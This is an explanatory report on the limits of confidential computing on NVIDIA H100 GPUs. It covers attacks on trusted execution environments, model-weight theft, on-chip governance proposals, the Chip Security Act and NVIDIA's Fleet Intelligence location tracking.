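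Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google found that a malicious host could also infer sensitive data from an Intel TDX machine by observing shared resources, such as the processor's cache. Intel said in its response, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the CVM can prevent such leaks by following the company's guidance. Customers therefore have to make sure that a program's pattern of memory accesses does not depend on its secrets.

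For an ordinary cloud customer, these software attacks are probably the greater danger until the fixes arrive. An intruder who gained control of a cloud company's hypervisors and firmware could carry out these attacks on many servers without entering a data centre. An interposer attack requires someone to open each server, but no patch will remove the weakness it exploits.

### A secure connection to the wrong machine

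A user can also receive accurate reports from an uncompromised machine and then send the data to a different one. Many confidential services use "attested TLS", which combines an attestation report with TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. The user's software checks the report, then sends its data over the encrypted connection.

Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect such a connection to a compromised machine, according to *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, an SC Media brief from July 2026. The client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for the compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of cryptographically binding the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

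The problem arises because a report proves that approved software is running in a genuine TEE, but not that the TEE is on the server the user meant to reach. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. One of the resulting vulnerability entries, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

CENSUS used a form of binding in its Google Cloud test, so anyone copying that procedure should first check whether it resists diversion. An IETF working group is adding formal verification (checking a protocol's properties with mathematical proofs) to its attestation standards.

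### Defences and their gaps

**Patches** are the main defence against Mior and Skyfall. They take effect only after the server maker releases the update and the cloud company installs it, so a broker should reject processor reports that show older firmware. Mior belongs to a family of attacks on the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor, and AMD's fix for Fabricked, an earlier attack in that family, does not address it. More flaws of this kind are likely. The ETH Zurich researchers argue in their *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* that this network has too many interacting settings to test exhaustively, and that the untrusted BIOS can still change them.

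**Lists of approved machines** are a response to stolen attestation keys. The user accepts reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists. A list would stop an attacker from using a key extracted from a server at home. It would also block the borrowed GPU report in the TEE.fail demonstration, which depended on a forged processor report. But someone has to inspect the machines and keep the list current, and an attacker who gains access to a listed machine can still use an interposer on it.

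**Proof of location** lets a cloud company vouch that a machine is in one of its data centres. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that people often confuse such proof of physical custody with attestation. Some clouds already provide part of what proof of location needs. Rezabek and colleagues (2026) cite the tokens that Microsoft's attestation service issues on Azure and the certificates that Google signs for the virtual security chips in its machines.

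In the design by Rezabek and colleagues, users still have to trust the cloud company to protect the hardware physically and to issue certificates honestly. This suits a customer worried about an intruder in the company's software, but it does not help if a technician installs an interposer inside the data centre or a government forces the company to hand over access to the server.

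## Protecting model weights and governing chips

The two proposed uses of the H100's protections involve different attackers. A developer guarding model weights wants to keep out thieves and can choose which machines receive the decryption key. When a government checks how a company uses its chips, the attacker may be the company itself, trying to deceive the government about chips in the company's own building.

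### Keeping weights from thieves

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

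RAND defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. It also lists eight measures that leading developers should treat as urgent, including confidential computing, keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and preparing for insider threats. RAND thought developers could complete most of the eight within about a year. It rated confidential computing harder than the rest but found strong industry consensus for it.

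Confidential computing also helps with the access problem. If a broker releases the weight key only to an attested CVM, the people who run the servers no longer need to be trusted with the weights. That applies in a developer's own data centre as much as in a rented one. But a thief has other routes to the weights, and CC mode blocks only some of them:

| Route to the weights | Does CC mode help? | Reason |
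| --- | --- | --- |
| An administrator or intruder reads memory through the hypervisor | Yes | The CVM's memory is encrypted, and firewalls close off the GPU's |
| The GPU's next user searches its memory for leftovers | Yes | The GPU wipes its memory before a new session |
| Someone puts an interposer on the processor's memory | No | TEE.fail and DDRop defeat the CVM |
| An attacker exploits a bug in software inside the CVM | No | That software handles the weights in plaintext |
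| An attacker steals the credentials that approve software or release keys | No | The broker sends the key to software of the attacker's choosing |
| An employee copies the weights from an unprotected research machine | No | CC mode covers only the machines that use it |
| A customer trains an imitation on the model's answers | No | The answers leave the CVM in normal use |

Researchers have demonstrated the interposer attacks. The other rows are inferences from the design.

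Bugs inside the CVM deserve the most attention, because a model that serves the public has to accept input from strangers. RAND recommends hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use a model, since most uses do not require reading the full weights. For the longer term, it suggests developing hardware similar to a hardware security module, a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. Such hardware would use the weights to answer queries but provide no way to copy them. An H100 with a CVM provides only part of this protection, because the weights pass through a general-purpose virtual machine with its own operating system, driver and serving program, and a flaw in any of these could expose them.

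RAND also suggests that developers physically limit how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights, which would slow theft even after an attacker has broken in. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. At one megabit per second, copying two terabytes would take about six months, while text answers would need only a small part of that capacity. CC mode doesn't limit the transfer rate, so the two measures complement each other.

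The size of the weights also makes CC mode harder to use. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a machine with eight GPUs in Protected PCIe mode has 640 GB in total. A two-terabyte model would have to run across several such machines, and the developer's own software would have to encrypt the traffic between CVMs.

RAND judged that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, such as a major intelligence service, was "currently not feasible". It thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors since then give no reason to think that CC mode makes this protection feasible. An interposer costs less than a laptop, and a state could pay a technician to install one.

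A rival can also gain a great deal without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and the experts consulted for the study rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every level. Confidential computing could hide training code from a cloud company, but it can't prevent researchers from revealing what they know.

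Some companies already use or offer confidential computing for AI services. Meta's Private Processing is meant to keep WhatsApp users' messages hidden from Meta itself. NVIDIA's reference design for proprietary models is closer to what RAND recommends, because it does not release the key that decrypts the model weights to any software image that is not on record.

### When the owner is the adversary

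The case for using chips to enforce rules starts from the weakness of export controls. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from a Washington think tank, argues that such controls must be very broad to work, which hurts American firms and alienates partner countries, and that smugglers evade them anyway. It proposes "on-chip governance mechanisms", an early name for hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning features in or around a chip that help verify or enforce rules on its use. CNAS describes two:

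- **Verification.** The chip's user makes a claim about a piece of work, such as how much computation a training run used or which dataset went into it. A TEE produces evidence for the claim, so the other party can check it without seeing the model or the data.
- **Operating licences.** A security module on the chip requires a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the owner obtained the chip illegally or refuses a required check, the issuer does not renew the key and the chip stops working.

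CNAS noted that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary parts. It estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps with 18 months to four years of work, most of it on physical security.

CNAS also warned that companies do not usually design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. How much stronger the features must become depends on the setting. Roughly, in CNAS's minimally adversarial setting the owner has little reason to cheat, in the covertly adversarial setting the owner will cheat only if nobody is likely to notice, and in the openly adversarial setting the owner will cheat regardless. A cloud customer's H100 fits none of these settings, because the customer who needs the proof also controls the software in the CVM.

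An example shows how far the H100 falls short as a verification tool. In October 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The size of a run is roughly:

operations ≈ N × T × F × u

Here N is the number of chips, T the running time in seconds, F the peak speed of one chip and u the fraction of that speed used. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. If u is 0.4, about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days would reach the threshold.

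Suppose this company owns 40,000 H100s and does not want to report its run. It can simply leave CC mode off, since the host controls that setting. The regulator then gets no proof of what the chips are doing. A law could treat missing proof as a violation, but the chip itself would not enforce that law.

The company could also turn CC mode on for 11,000 of its chips, run approved software on them, and send the regulator 11,000 valid reports, but those reports would not cover its other 29,000 chips. Attestation can show that certain work ran on certain chips, but it cannot rule out other work elsewhere. For that, the regulator needs a reliable count of the company's chips. CNAS acknowledges that on-chip mechanisms would need support from a system for tracking who owns the chips.

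A GPU report does not identify the workload, so a regulator would have to rely on the processor's report. The regulator could approve a CVM image that counts operations during training and signs the total. But the company has physical access to its own servers, so it could use the TEE.fail attack to forge the processor's report.

Measuring u is a further problem, because CC mode switches off the obvious source, the GPU's performance counters, which record how busy the chip's parts are. A regulator who knew only N and T would have to allow for any value of u up to 1, and the run in the example could be as large as 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. NVIDIA's developer mode keeps the counters on but gives up part of the secrecy that makes a company willing to be checked. Approved software can count operations without giving up that secrecy, though this again depends on the processor's report.

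These objections are inferences from how the H100 works, since nobody has publicly tried to use it to police an unwilling owner. Most of them apply to the H100 as sold, not to the CNAS proposal, which asks for new hardware. In the CNAS design, a hardened security module on every high-end chip would stop the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where required, a current licence, so an owner who refused to take part would have no working chip.

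CNAS suggests starting sooner, with firmware updates that add a simple operating licence to chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. The owner of an H100 might avoid such an update by installing an older driver, which would load firmware that lacks the licence check but still has a valid signature. The update would therefore work only if the chip also rejected older firmware.

To counter physical attacks, CNAS proposes first making chips "tamper-evident", so that any interference leaves permanent marks that an inspector can find. Later generations would be fully tamper-proof and need fewer inspections. CNAS also recommends public prizes for finding flaws, and would let companies export chips to riskier places only as security improves.

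Tamper evidence can deter an owner who fears being caught, but only if inspectors can get in, so it does little against a government that turns them away. An inspector who examined only the GPU would also miss a TEE.fail interposer on the processor's memory. Either the tamper-evident seal must therefore enclose the whole server, or the GPU must prove what it is running without depending on the processor.

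### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have concentrated on the narrower matter of where exported chips end up. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces export controls, has very limited resources for tracing them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Smugglers often buy through shell companies in countries that the controls do not cover, and after the first export BIS has no reliable way to follow the chips, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

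Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it, that version would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms", such as periodic location checks, before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. By November 2026 the draft allowed companies to track chips through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company attestation here is a statement by the company and involves no cryptography. None of the three options requires CC mode.

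The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

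The signal-based option relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Without the signature, any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place.

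*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a policy institute that supports such checks, finds that software alone could verify a chip's location, soon and fairly cheaply. It recommends combining the checks with a central register of chips. The Georgetown research centre CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also cannot show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting GPUs in Malaysia would pass the check.

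### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA already has a tool for this purpose, Fleet Intelligence. It began as an optional service that helps data centres monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (younger companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than a quarter of the number in the smuggling estimate. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start, which chip models it will cover or what will happen to providers that refuse.

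Fleet Intelligence uses attestation but no other part of confidential computing. A program on the server sends the GPU's attestation report to NRAS, NVIDIA's remote attestation service, daily or on request, as NVIDIA explains in its introduction to the tool.

The H100 lacks even this part. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a set-up guide for the tool, attestation currently works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only on systems that are not in CC mode. An H100 can report its health and usage to Fleet Intelligence, but it can't include signed proof of its identity. The same chip can attest itself to a cloud customer. On newer GPUs, an operator who turns on CC mode to protect a customer's data loses the attestation that Fleet Intelligence would use in an audit.

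The GPU's signed measurements do not include its location, so a tracking system must get it from other sources. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses data from the server and communication delays. The server belongs to the company under audit, and outside CC mode no CVM measurement covers the program that collects the data. The design therefore suggests that the company might be able to feed the system false information. A timed reply signed by the GPU would be harder to fake, but the GPU's signing time would have to be predictable, because each millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

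A smuggler will not install the software, so the tool can help only if someone notices that a chip has stopped reporting. Noticing this again requires a list of who bought which chips.

### The dispute over mandatory controls

NVIDIA objects most strongly to remote shutdown. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

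Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, disputes the claim about feasibility. According to Newsroom America, he says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that the company could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment on his account. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad weakens the industry's argument, at least for a tool that needs no new hardware.

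Supporters also reject the comparison with backdoors. CNAS argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure access, and compares operating licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software. This answers the objection about secrecy but only part of the one about security. Someone who stole the key that signs licences could unlock smuggled chips, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down legitimate data centres. A location check carries much less of this risk because it only reports where a chip is. NVIDIA describes its own program as read-only, so it can promote tracking while opposing a kill switch.

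Richard Rudometkin, who works for a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that new US export rules already put vetted customers through another layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval to buy GPUs.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that people will get around any single point of control, and that smaller models that need fewer advanced chips are becoming more valuable. This is a good reason not to rely on chips alone, but a weaker argument against location checks, because their supporters mostly want to help an overstretched agency decide which data centres to inspect.
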